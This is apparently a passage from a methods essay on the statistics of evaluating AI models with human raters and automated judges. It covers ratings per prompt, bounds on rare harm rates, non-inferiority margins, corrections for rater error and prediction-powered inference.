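Published advice on how to divide a fixed number of ratings looks contradictory. Some researchers recommend one rating per item, and others recommend more than ten.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues studied human evaluation of machine translation. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems on 181 documents, with three translators rating each translation. The researchers simulated thousands of smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and measured how often a repeat study would put systems in the same order wherever the original had found a significant difference.

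For the same total number of ratings, rating each translation once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Rankings were also much more stable when the same person rated every system's translation of a document, a safeguard the running example shares. For English–German, this roughly doubled the stability compared with assigning translations to raters freely.

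Translators' disagreements about single documents largely averaged out, which helps explain why one rating per translation was enough. Two translators' rankings of the English–Chinese systems had a correlation of only 0.29 on a single document, but 0.85 over all the documents they shared. For English–German, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.69. Riley and colleagues caution that their raters were experts who knew the task well, and that they tested no more than two ratings per translation, so less experienced raters might give different results.

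In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They simulated two models that label texts, for instance as toxic or not, and compared the models' labels with those of many people. One model gave labels in the same proportions as people did, while the other model's proportions were slightly distorted. They looked for the smallest total number of ratings that would reveal the difference, and the best way to divide those ratings between more texts and more raters per text.

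The best number of ratings per item depended on how the models were scored. If a model only had to match the majority label, one or two ratings per item worked best for the toxicity data, DICES-350 (the safety ratings described earlier) and D3CODE. If the score measured how closely the model reproduced the spread of human opinion, the best number was usually much higher. On DICES-350 it was 80 ratings for each of about six conversations, which are too few conversations to generalize from.

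Korn and Welty (2026) summarise this work for a wider audience in *Building better AI benchmarks*, concluding that evaluators often need more than ten raters per item, but that adding items helps more if the aim is to match a majority vote. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) ran similar simulations with numerical ratings in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They found that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures, and that one of these measures needed at least 25 raters with 1,000 items.

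#### Different quantities need different designs

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers were estimating different things. Riley and colleagues estimated each system's average score. A single rating of a translation is noisy, but it is as likely to be too high as too low, so the errors average out over many documents.

Errors in the measured distance between a model's labels and human opinion don't average out in the same way. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain comment toxic, and one model predicts 60% while another predicts 90%. If an evaluator asks only one person, the observed share is either 100% or 0%. The correct prediction has a 60% chance of being 40 points off and a 40% chance of being 60 points off, for an average error of 48 points. The prediction of 90% is 10 or 90 points off with the same probabilities, for an average error of 42 points.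 The worse model looks better, and adding thousands of similar comments with one rating each would only make the wrong result more certain. With ten ratings per comment, the average errors are about 12 and 30 points, so the better model scores better.

A claim that one version's answers are better on average resembles the problem Riley and colleagues studied, so one or two ratings per prompt will usually be best. Homan and colleagues say their method needs a different measure when people rate a model's written answers and there are no human labels to match.

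Many ratings per prompt do make sense for some claims about alignment. A single rating is useless if a developer wants to know how well a model anticipates the range of human opinion, whether a substantial minority objects to a particular answer, or which prompts the new version handles worse. In the running example, measuring the gain on one prompt with a standard error of 0.25 points would take about 30 raters.

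#### When prompts are expensive

The cost of prompts also matters. Ellis derives the most efficient balance between recruiting more people for an experiment and measuring each person more thoroughly. With prompts in place of people, the formula becomes:

best number of ratings per prompt = √((residual / prompt component) × (cost of a prompt / cost of a rating))

The cost of a prompt includes writing it and producing both answers. The formula assumes plenty of raters are available. In the running example, the residual is three times the prompt component. If a prompt costs as much as a rating, the best number of ratings per prompt is √3, or about 1.7. If an expert must write each prompt and it costs ten times as much as a rating, the best number is √30, or between five and six. If prompts cost almost nothing, such as a random sample of users' messages, the developer should collect one rating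 per prompt.

#### Keeping track of who rated what

The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* and the work by Homan and colleagues treat every rating as independent, as if nobody rated more than one item. Pandita and colleagues dropped this assumption in their 2026 follow-up. They resampled real ratings but kept each person's judgments together, so a severe rater remained severe across items.

The effect was largest in a dataset of social media comments, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments. The number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 by four of the eight measures, and to 1,000 by three others. The fivefold increase is approximate because the researchers tried just a few totals, with none between 1,000 and 2,500. On DICES-350, the required total mostly stayed the same, although the p-values were higher.

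This is the same problem as dividing by √300 in the running example. But taking the raters into account didn't always change the best way to divide the ratings. One rating per comment was still best for matching the majority label on the social media comments.

### How small studies exaggerate

A study with low power will miss most real improvements and will usually overstate the size of those it finds. Suppose the new version in the running example is truly better by 0.15 points. With a standard error of 0.161, the study has about 15% power. The smallest significant gain is 1.96 × 0.161, or 0.32, so any significant gain is at least twice the true one. The table shows how this changes with study size.

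| Design | Standard error | Power for a true gain of 0.15 | Smallest significant gain | Average significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 prompts, 5 raters, crossed | 0.161 | 15% | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 300 prompts, 25 raters, one rating each | 0.100 | 32% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 480 prompts, 40 raters, one rating each | 0.079 | 47% | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 1,020 prompts, 100 raters, one rating each | 0.053 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.17 |

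Statisticians call this exaggeration a type M error, for magnitude. A type S error is a significant result with the wrong sign. In the smallest study, about one significant result in 80 would favour the old version, although the new one is better.

The exaggeration comes from paying attention only to significant results, even if each study is done properly. This happens when developers announce improvements but don't report the comparisons that showed no difference. Matheson notes that noisy measurement shrinks standardised effects on average but also makes them vary more, so a literature made up of significant results can still contain many overestimates.

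Planning the next study around an overestimated gain makes that study too small. A developer who saw a gain of 0.40 and planned to detect a gain of that size would collect only about a seventh of the ratings needed to detect the true gain of 0.15. The study would probably find no significant gain, and people might wrongly conclude that the model had not improved.

#### Testing several versions and reporting the best

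Developers often train several candidate versions and report only the one that scores highest. In the earlier example, none of the ten candidates was better than the old version, but the highest-scoring one appeared to gain about 0.18 points. Under the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of the ten looks significantly better is about 14%, compared with 2.5% for a single candidate.

Choosing the best of several candidates also exaggerates real gains. If all ten candidates are truly better by 0.15 points, the highest-scoring one will show a gain of about 0.33 on average. That gain will be statistically significant about half the time, although each candidate alone has only a 15% chance of a significant result. The developer should at least report how many candidates were tested.

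One solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of ten candidates would need a p-value below 0.005. Keeping 80% power at that threshold takes about 70% more prompts, raters and ratings for every candidate.

Retesting only the best candidate with new prompts and new raters is usually cheaper, and the ordinary 5% threshold then applies again. The developer should report the gain from the second round, even though it will probably be smaller.

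## Showing that harm is rare or that nothing has got worse

Sometimes a developer only needs to show that a new version almost never gives dangerous answers, or that it is no worse than the old one. These claims usually take more ratings to support than a claim of improvement. When failures are rare, raters read hundreds of harmless answers for every failure they find. To show that a version is no worse, a study must be precise enough to rule out any deterioration that would matter, and the smallest deterioration that matters is often smaller than the gains developers hope for.

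A non-significant difference doesn't show that two versions are equal. In *PresenceBench* (2026), human raters found safety failures in 6 of 72 answers from models set up to adapt to the user's state, and in 1 of 72 from the same models without that setup. The difference was not significant (p = 0.116), but its 95% interval ran from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points. The setup may make no difference to safety, or it may add a failure to almost one answer in six. The researchers did not claim that it made the models more or less safe.

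A smaller study is more likely to find no significant difference, even when a real one exists. OpenAI reported that a feature for recognising risks that emerge over time left everyday answers "broadly comparable", with no meaningful user preference. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of judgments. If 200 independent judgments split evenly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 57%, so users could still prefer the old answers by 57% to 43%.

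### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer with probability *p*, independently each time. The chance that *n* answers are all safe is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. After 300 clean answers, the true failure rate could still be 1%.

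| Clean answers | Upper 95% bound | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1% | Chance if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 55% | 94% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 59% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost 0 | 5% |

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had no complications. If raters find one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and if they find two, to about 6.3/*n*. One unsafe answer in 300 is therefore compatible with a true rate of 1.6%.

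The *n* in the rule is the number of independent answers, not ratings. If the five raters in the running example judged all 60 of the new version's answers safe, they would produce 300 clean ratings, but the bound would be 5%, not 1%. Similar prompts also weaken the result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example with 25 prompts from each template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, which reduces the effective number of prompts to 29% of the actual number. By that approximation, 300 prompts with no harmful answers rule out only harm rates above 3.4%.

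Kaur also shows how easy it is to lose track of the unit of analysis. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its Claude 2 model had given a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts, a rate with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

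A finding of no harm also applies only to prompts like those in the test, and only to harms that raters would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when they report none.

### Detecting a fall in a rare failure rate

To compare failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a study with separate samples of independent answers needs this many answers per version:

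*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For a fall from 2% to 1%, with the usual values of 1.96 and 0.84, this is 7.85 × 0.0295/0.0001, or about 2,300. The table shows how the number grows as failures become rarer.

| Fall in the failure rate | Answers per version for 80% power | Expected failures, old version | Expected failures, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
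| 20% to 10% | 196 | 39 | 20 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 46 | 23 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 | 47 | 23 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 | 24 |

The study needs roughly the same number of failures in each row, but the number of harmless answers raters must read to find them varies.

Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose the old version fails on 2% of prompts, and the new version fails on half of those and no others. The exact McNemar test uses only the prompts on which just one version fails. Here that is always the old version, so six such prompts are enough for a significant result, and a test with about 800 prompts in total has 80% power to detect the improvement. If failures instead occur at random, regardless of the prompt, using the same prompts barely reduces the number needed.

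### Testing that the new version is not worse

A non-inferiority test checks whether the new version is worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. An equivalence test also checks whether it is better by more than the margin, which matters less to a developer who would welcome an improvement.

Suppose raters choose between the two versions' answers, and the developer considers a true win rate of 47% or more acceptable, a margin of 3 percentage points. The test starts from the assumption that the new version is unacceptable and looks for evidence against it. If the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval for the win rate is above 47%, the version passes. If the versions are in fact equally good, a study with 80% power needs:

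*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.25/0.03² ≈ 1,700 independent judgments

With 1,700 judgments, the standard error is 1.2 points, so the new version passes if it wins at least 49.0% of them. This means it can pass even if it loses slightly more often than it wins. If its true win rate is 49%, the study needs about 3,900 judgments for the same power, because that rate is only 2 points above the 47% limit.

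Medical regulators usually require a stricter test. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting a treatment that is worse by exactly the margin. To meet that standard, the study needs about 2,200 judgments.

The running example did not establish an improvement, but it could pass a test of this kind. Its interval for the gain ran from −0.11 to 0.61 points. If the developer had set a margin of 0.2 points beforehand, the study would show that the new version is not worse by more than 0.2 points on average. It would fail with a margin of 0.1 points, because the interval includes losses of up to 0.11.

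Careless rating hides real differences between two versions of a model, which makes an improvement harder to show but a non-inferiority test easier to pass. If all the raters in the 1,700-judgment study clicked at random, the new version would pass about 80% of the time, however bad it was. The European Medicines Agency therefore wants evidence that a trial could have detected a difference, ideally from a third group of patients who receive a placebo. A developer could do something similar by mixing in answers from a deliberately weakened model and checking that raters mark them down.

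#### Who should set the margin

Statistics alone can't determine the margin, because it depends on a judgment about how much harm is acceptable. Three percentage points may be reasonable for general preferences, but if 1% of answers are now unsafe, that margin would allow the rate to quadruple to 4%. A margin of half a point is more defensible there, but it requires about 4,900 answers per version, even if both versions truly fail 1% of the time. Half a point would still allow up to 5,000 more unsafe answers in a million such conversations, and whoever approves the margin should see that figure.

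Developers have an incentive to choose a wide margin, since doubling it cuts the required sample to a quarter. The European Medicines Agency says that margins for safety should be based on how much added risk is clinically acceptable, and recommends consulting experts or patient representatives. For answers to people in distress, clinicians and people who have been through such crises seem better placed to choose the margin than the team that trained the model. The agency also rejects choosing a margin just because a feasible trial can achieve it. If no affordable study can rule out a harmful difference, researchers should say so.

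AI researchers don't always follow this advice. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points because that is the smallest difference its 2,000 test items can resolve, and states that the consequences of errors played no part in the choice. *PRISM* (2026) tests equivalence within 7 points and labels the analysis exploratory. A reviewer suggested that margin, and the researchers adopted it after seeing the main results. In *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), compressed models of two sizes narrowly failed a test with a 3-point margin, each with a p-value of 0.051 after a correction for testing four sizes. A slightly wider margin would probably have reversed both results, so it matters when the researchers fixed the margin. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) used a margin of 5 points, which the researchers set before the runs, promising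 to report the outcome either way. One model passed and another clearly failed.

Even a sensible margin can fail over several releases, because small declines that are each within the margin can add up to an unacceptable one. *TAME* (2026) shows a related problem in AI systems that repeatedly revise their own prompts. When the system accepted any revision that scored higher on a small sample, 45% of accepted revisions brought no real gain, and in 7 of 10 runs the score on separate test questions fell more than 0.02 below an earlier level. Requiring a gain of at least one standard error prevented such falls. A developer can also protect against slow decline by comparing each release with a fixed older version as well as with its predecessor.

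### When raters make mistakes

The calculations for unsafe answers so far assume that raters recognise every one and never flag a safe one. Suppose instead that they catch 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones. If the true rate is 1%, they correctly flag 0.9% of all answers and wrongly flag 1.98%, for a measured rate of 2.9%. If safety training halves the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only to 2.4%. Detecting that change with 80% power takes about 21,000 answers per version, compared with 4,700 if raters made no mistakes.

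False alarms cause most of the error in the measured rate of harm because there are so many safe answers to misjudge. If 1% of answers are harmful, more than two thirds of the flagged answers are safe.

A standard correction, published by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen in 1978, works backwards from the measured rate. If *s* is the share of unsafe answers that raters catch and *f* the share of safe ones they flag:

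true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here (0.0288 − 0.02)/0.88 gives 0.01, as it should. In practice, *s* and *f* come from a calibration set, a collection of answers whose correct labels are known, usually from experts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance when all three quantities are estimates. Although they write about AI judges, the formula applies equally to people:

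variance = [*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*(safe) + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*(unsafe)] / (*s* − *f*)²

where *m* is the measured rate, *t* the corrected rate, and *n*(safe) and *n*(unsafe) the numbers of safe and unsafe answers in the calibration set. With 5,000 rated answers and a calibration set of 500 safe and 100 unsafe ones, the corrected rate of 1.0% has a standard error of 0.75 points, so the interval includes zero and extends to about 2.5%. If the error rates were known exactly, the standard error would be 0.27. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 500 safe answers to estimate how often raters raise false alarms, so that is where extra expert labels would help most.

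With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled examples for one of the error rates on a film dataset, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced the difference between two conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

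In a comparison of two versions, *f* cancels if raters make the same mistakes on both, and the corrected difference is the measured one divided by *s* − *f*. Dividing by 0.88 enlarges the difference and its standard error equally, so the study still needs 21,000 answers per version. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that raters make the same mistakes on both versions. If the new version only sounds more careful, and raters wrongly flag 1.5% of its safe answers instead of 2%, the measured rate falls from 2.9% to 2.4%, just as it would if the true rate had halved, even though safety hasn't changed.

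### Designs that need fewer ratings

#### Oversampling risky prompts

If a developer can guess which prompts are likely to draw unsafe answers, raters can check more of the answers to those prompts. Suppose an automatic filter marks 5% of users' prompts as risky. The model fails on 8% of these and on 0.1% of the rest, so the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 0.5%. A random sample of 2,000 answers would contain about ten failures and give a standard error of 0.16 percentage points. Rating 1,000 answers from each group instead, and weighting each group's failure rate by its share of prompts, gives a standard error of 0.10 points. A random sample would have to include about 4,500 answers to match this.

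The weighting keeps the estimate unbiased even if the filter is poor, provided every prompt has some chance of selection. Pinterest uses this method daily to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined risk scores with sampling from separate groups and estimated a digit classifier's 1% error rate about nine times as efficiently as with random sampling. A poor filter can still waste effort, since in their test on a breast cancer dataset, a badly matched risk score used alone did slightly worse than random sampling.

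Weighting also makes the result depend heavily on a few ratings. In the example above, a failure among the ordinary prompts counts 19 times as much as one among the risky prompts, so a single false alarm among the ordinary prompts would raise the estimated rate by almost 0.1 points. When an estimate changes unexpectedly, Dobi and colleagues send the most influential positives to experts. The method also needs a population to weight back to, and prompts invented by testers don't have one.

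*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples answers from a model altered to fail more often, rather than looking for risky prompts, and uses them to estimate the original model's failure rate. One of its two estimates can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces, and the other depends on the failure rate changing in a regular way as the alteration weakens.

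#### A second review of flagged answers

When harm is rare, most flagged answers are false alarms, and a second check can remove most of them with little extra work. In 5,000 answers with a true failure rate of 1%, the raters described above would flag 144. If a second rater with the same error rates judged those 144 independently, about 42 would remain flagged, of which 40 would be unsafe. With this second check, detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 6,200 answers per version instead of 21,000.

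However, the two raters together miss 19% of unsafe answers, so the measured rate is too low. Finding the missed ones would mean rereading thousands of unflagged answers. Second raters may also repeat the first rater's mistakes on ambiguous answers, especially if they know that someone has already flagged them. The developer must also review both versions' flags in the same way, because rechecking only the results that look bad for the new version would make it seem safer than it is.

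#### Continuing until the estimate is precise enough

A developer who doesn't know the failure rate in advance can keep collecting answers until raters have found a set number of failures. The standard error, as a share of the rate, is then about 1/√(number of failures), or about 20% with 25 failures. Finding 25 failures takes around 2,500 answers at a rate of 1% and 25,000 at 0.1%. Dividing failures by answers slightly overstates the rate on average, because the study always stops on a failure. With ten failures the overstatement is about 11%, which the developer can remove by subtracting one from both numbers before dividing.

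Stopping when the interval looks narrow enough is riskier. If the first 50 answers are clean, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the harm rate at 6%. Stopping as soon as the difference between two versions becomes significant is worse still. With five equally spaced checks at the 5% level, two equally safe versions will appear different about 14% of the time.

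### OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations

OpenAI's 2025 review of sensitive conversations shows how far using hard cases can reduce the number of answers needed. It found a 39% reduction in undesired answers about psychosis and similar emergencies with a sample of 677 answers. That sample probably includes both models' answers, or about 340 each, because the review's three samples add up to 1,814 and the clinicians read "more than 1,800" answers.

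OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates. If 50% of GPT-4o's answers were undesired, a 39% reduction would be more than five standard errors from zero. At 20% it would be 2.8, and at 10% only 1.9. These figures assume the answers are independent and don't allow for differences between clinicians. Since OpenAI chose conversations likely to draw bad answers, the higher rates seem more plausible, and the sample is probably large enough to show an improvement on those conversations.

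The same sample would be far too small to detect a similar improvement in a rare failure, because detecting a 39% reduction from a rate of 2% requires about 4,100 answers per version. Even if all 340 of GPT-5's answers had been acceptable, the true failure rate could still have been 0.9%.

Random sampling of ordinary use wouldn't solve this, because the relevant messages are so rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so finding 340 would mean searching about 3.4 million. It also warns that for something this rare, even an accurate detector can flag more false cases than real ones. OpenAI estimates that undesired answers to such messages fell by 65% in actual use, but its announcement gives no sample size or confidence interval.

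Small declines are just as hard to establish. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports higher scores for the October version than the August one in most of the listed categories of forbidden content, but a fall from 0.933 to 0.925 on extremism. If each score is the share of answers that were acceptable, reliably detecting a decline of that size would take about 16,000 answers per version.

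## Whether automated judges can make up for few human ratings

Language models can rate answers far more cheaply than people can. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, three models produced 50,760 safety ratings for about $12. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made an early case for replacing slow, costly human ratings with model ratings. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* that a judge with a single plain rubric sometimes matched or beat non-expert graders at less than a thousandth of the cost, although their human comparison was a small pilot.

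A judge may still prefer one version for reasons that people don't share. To address this, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes combining many judge ratings with a small calibration set rated by both the judge and people. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) takes judges' bias as given and uses human ratings to correct for it, whereas most researchers try to build better judges.

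### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known correction comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). For an average, this correction is essentially the difference estimator that survey statisticians already used.

Suppose the developer in the running example has 2,060 prompts. Both versions answer all of them, and a judge scores every answer on the 7-point scale. The developer picks 60 prompts at random, and the five raters score the answers to those.

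1. On the 2,000 prompts that only the judge rated, the new version's average gain is 0.40 points.
2. On the other 60, the judge finds a gain of 0.42 and the raters find 0.25, so the judge overstates the gain by 0.17.
3. Subtracting this error gives a corrected gain of 0.40 − 0.17 = 0.23.
4. The error of 0.17 is itself an estimate from 60 prompts, so the confidence interval has to allow for it:

variance = variance of the judge's errors/60 + variance of the judge's gains/2,000

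An error is the judge's gain on one prompt minus the raters' average gain on it. If the errors have a variance of 0.576 and the judge's gains a variance of 0.96, the variance of the estimated gain is 0.0096 + 0.0005, or about 0.010. This figure treats the five raters' average as the truth. To make a claim about other raters too, the analyst must add the usual rater term of 0.010, because a preference that these five share shifts all 60 errors in the same direction. The standard error is then 0.142, compared with 0.161 without the judge, and the 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.51.

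The judge's scores alone would have given a narrow interval, 0.36 to 0.44, but it doesn't account for the judge's bias. Having the judge score more prompts hardly helps, since the standard error would be 0.140 even with an unlimited number.

### How closely the judge must track the raters

The correction works for any judge, but a poor one can make the estimate less precise. In the example, the judge's gains correlate at 0.7 with the raters' average gains. If the correlation were 0.3, the errors would vary more than the human ratings do, and the standard error would rise to 0.181.

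A later version of the method avoids this by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 if the judge adds little. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human-rated prompts the combined data are then worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*))

Here *n* is the number of human-rated prompts, *N* is the total number of prompts and ρ is the correlation between judge and raters. The table applies the formula to the running example, assuming that the judge's gains vary as much as the raters' averages and that the best weight is known.

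| Correlation with the raters' average | Standard error, unweighted | Standard error, weighted | Effective number of human-rated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 0.161 | 0.161 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 0.181 | 0.157 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 79 |
| 0.7 | 0.142 | 0.136 | 114 |
| 0.79 | 0.131 | 0.128 | 153 |

The last row shows the best case for this panel. The average of five raters has a reliability of about 0.63, so even a judge that perfectly predicted the average opinion of all possible raters would correlate with the panel's average at only √0.63, or about 0.79.

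Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction for the judge's errors can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the reduction was even smaller. This matters most to developers of the strongest models, who may have no stronger model to use as a judge.

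The developer can gain more by spreading the 300 human ratings over 300 prompts and 25 raters, which lowers the standard error to 0.100 without a judge. Adding the judge then lowers it only to about 0.093, because single ratings are noisier than averages of five ratings, so the judge's correlation with them would be only about 0.44.

### Why a kappa of 0.7 is not enough

Researchers often check an automated judge against a small set of human ratings, report a kappa of about 0.7, and then analyse the judge's scores as if people had given them. Arawjo tested this practice in simulations and on real data while developing evalstats, a free software package for small evaluations.

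As with human raters, agreement about individual answers doesn't show whether the judge's errors favour one version. Suppose two versions are equally good, but the judge gives the new one an extra 0.10 points because its answers are longer. This shift barely changes kappa on a 7-point scale, but with 2,000 prompts and the standard deviation from the example, it is 4.5 standard errors from zero.

In Arawjo's simulations of ratings on ordered scales, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was about 0.80 to 0.90, which many researchers would call almost perfect. This is probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when a judge has little random error. For yes-or-no judgments, higher kappas reduced the risk, but one simulated judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time.

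The real data were 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo averaged the scores of six judge models, whose kappa with the human ratings was 0.66 on a random sample of 30 essays per topic. The judges' scores alone showed a significant difference (p = 0.0002), mainly because the judges had overrated essays on one topic. After correction with the human ratings of those 120 essays, the p-value was 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples of human ratings, the corrected test found a significant difference in 5% of them, the rate expected when the topics don't differ in quality.

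#### Fewer than 100 prompts

Arawjo also tested statistical methods on samples of 15 to 100 items. Many researchers calculate confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result on many random resamples of their data, but the usual bootstrap intervals were too narrow at these sizes. In a test of eight instructions for a small model on 20 items, a common bootstrap interval contained the true difference between two instructions 88% of the time instead of the intended 95%. The package uses wider intervals. These showed that the worst instruction was worse than another in only 3% of samples with 20 items, and in 97% of samples with 80 items.

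Corrections for judge bias need enough human ratings. The package reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 human-rated items per condition, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. People must rate a random sample of the items, and for paired comparisons they must rate both versions' answers to the same prompts. Arawjo considers a judge worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using if it is below 0.2. At 0.4, adding the judge helps about as much as collecting 50% more human ratings. In the plan with 25 raters and 300 prompts, the judge's ρ² would be just under 0.2.

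A perfect match on a small sample can also mislead. If the judge agrees with all 30 human ratings, the correction estimates the judge's error as exactly zero, with no uncertainty. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items, one that the judge rates slightly too high and one that it rates slightly too low, to keep the interval from becoming too narrow.

### Combining ratings prompt by prompt

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average, but a developer may also want to know which prompts the new version handles worse. Finding out from human ratings alone would take about 30 raters per prompt in the running example. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026) try to do it with far fewer raters in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*.

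Their method assumes that a small number of hidden skills, ten in their experiments, explain the ratings. Each model has a level of each skill, each prompt requires each skill to some degree, and each rater gives each skill a certain weight. The model's performance on a prompt, as that rater sees it, is:

performance = sum over the ten skills of (model's level × prompt's requirement × rater's weight)

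The analyst first estimates the models' levels and the prompts' requirements from the automated judges' ratings alone, then holds these estimates fixed and uses the human ratings only to estimate the human weights and the cut-offs between points on the rating scale. This leaves so few unknowns that a small human sample can be enough.

BigGen Bench has 695 prompts, each with answers from four models and human scores for those answers. Maia Polo and colleagues used 10% of the human scores, fewer than one for every two prompts, and could distinguish some of the models within categories of tasks. On all three datasets they tried, their method predicted unseen human ratings better than methods that used human ratings alone.

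These predictions depend on stronger assumptions than a corrected average does. The method treats all the people as a single rater, so it can't show how much they disagree. If none of the judges respond to something people care about, no choice of weights can recover it. The standard intervals also treat the first step as exact, and can be too narrow when there are many human ratings. When comparing Llama 3.3 70B with the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the method found Llama better on about 8% of prompts, although nobody had compared the two on most of the prompts. A developer could use such results to decide which prompts people should check next.

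### Disagreement between judge models

The choice of judge also matters. The $12 safety experiment in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* used 141 answers that four chatbots gave to 36 prompts about hazards such as self-harm and violent crime. Three judge models classified each answer as safe or unsafe, with five wordings of the instructions, three randomness settings and eight repeats.

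The interaction between answer and judge accounted for 43.9% of the variance, and the wording of the instructions for about 4%. The judges called 94% of the answers safe, and most of the disagreement came from a few borderline cases. Messing calculates that using one judge instead of three would roughly double the variance of the estimated safety rate, while rewriting the instructions would achieve little. These figures describe three language models and don't show how much human raters disagree about safety, so a developer can't use them to plan a human panel.

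The 4% is probably too low even for judge models, because a single language model wrote all the alternative wordings, which may have been very similar. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that typos, extra line breaks and synonyms in the instructions noticeably affected the consistency of many judges that rated summaries and dialogues.

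Messing also compared scores with pairwise choices, using 150 items about political ideology.

| Source of variance | Scores from 1 to 5 | Choices between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between items in the same category | 72.4% | 13.1% |
| Interaction of item and judge | 12.8% | 29.7% |
| Overall differences between judges | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| Residual | 9.1% | 31.4% |

Using only one judge would increase the variance of the average by 23% for scores and by 101% for choices. The two tasks also differed in how the questions were set up, so the response format may not explain the whole difference. Some of the judges' choices depended on the order of the answers. In a pilot, they picked the second answer about 81% of the time.

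### Errors that judges share

Averaging over several judges reduces the effect of their disagreements but leaves any bias they share. For instance, judges often favor longer responses, as in Kishore's simulation. If judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, *k* judges provide about as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. The same formula applies to clusters of similar prompts.

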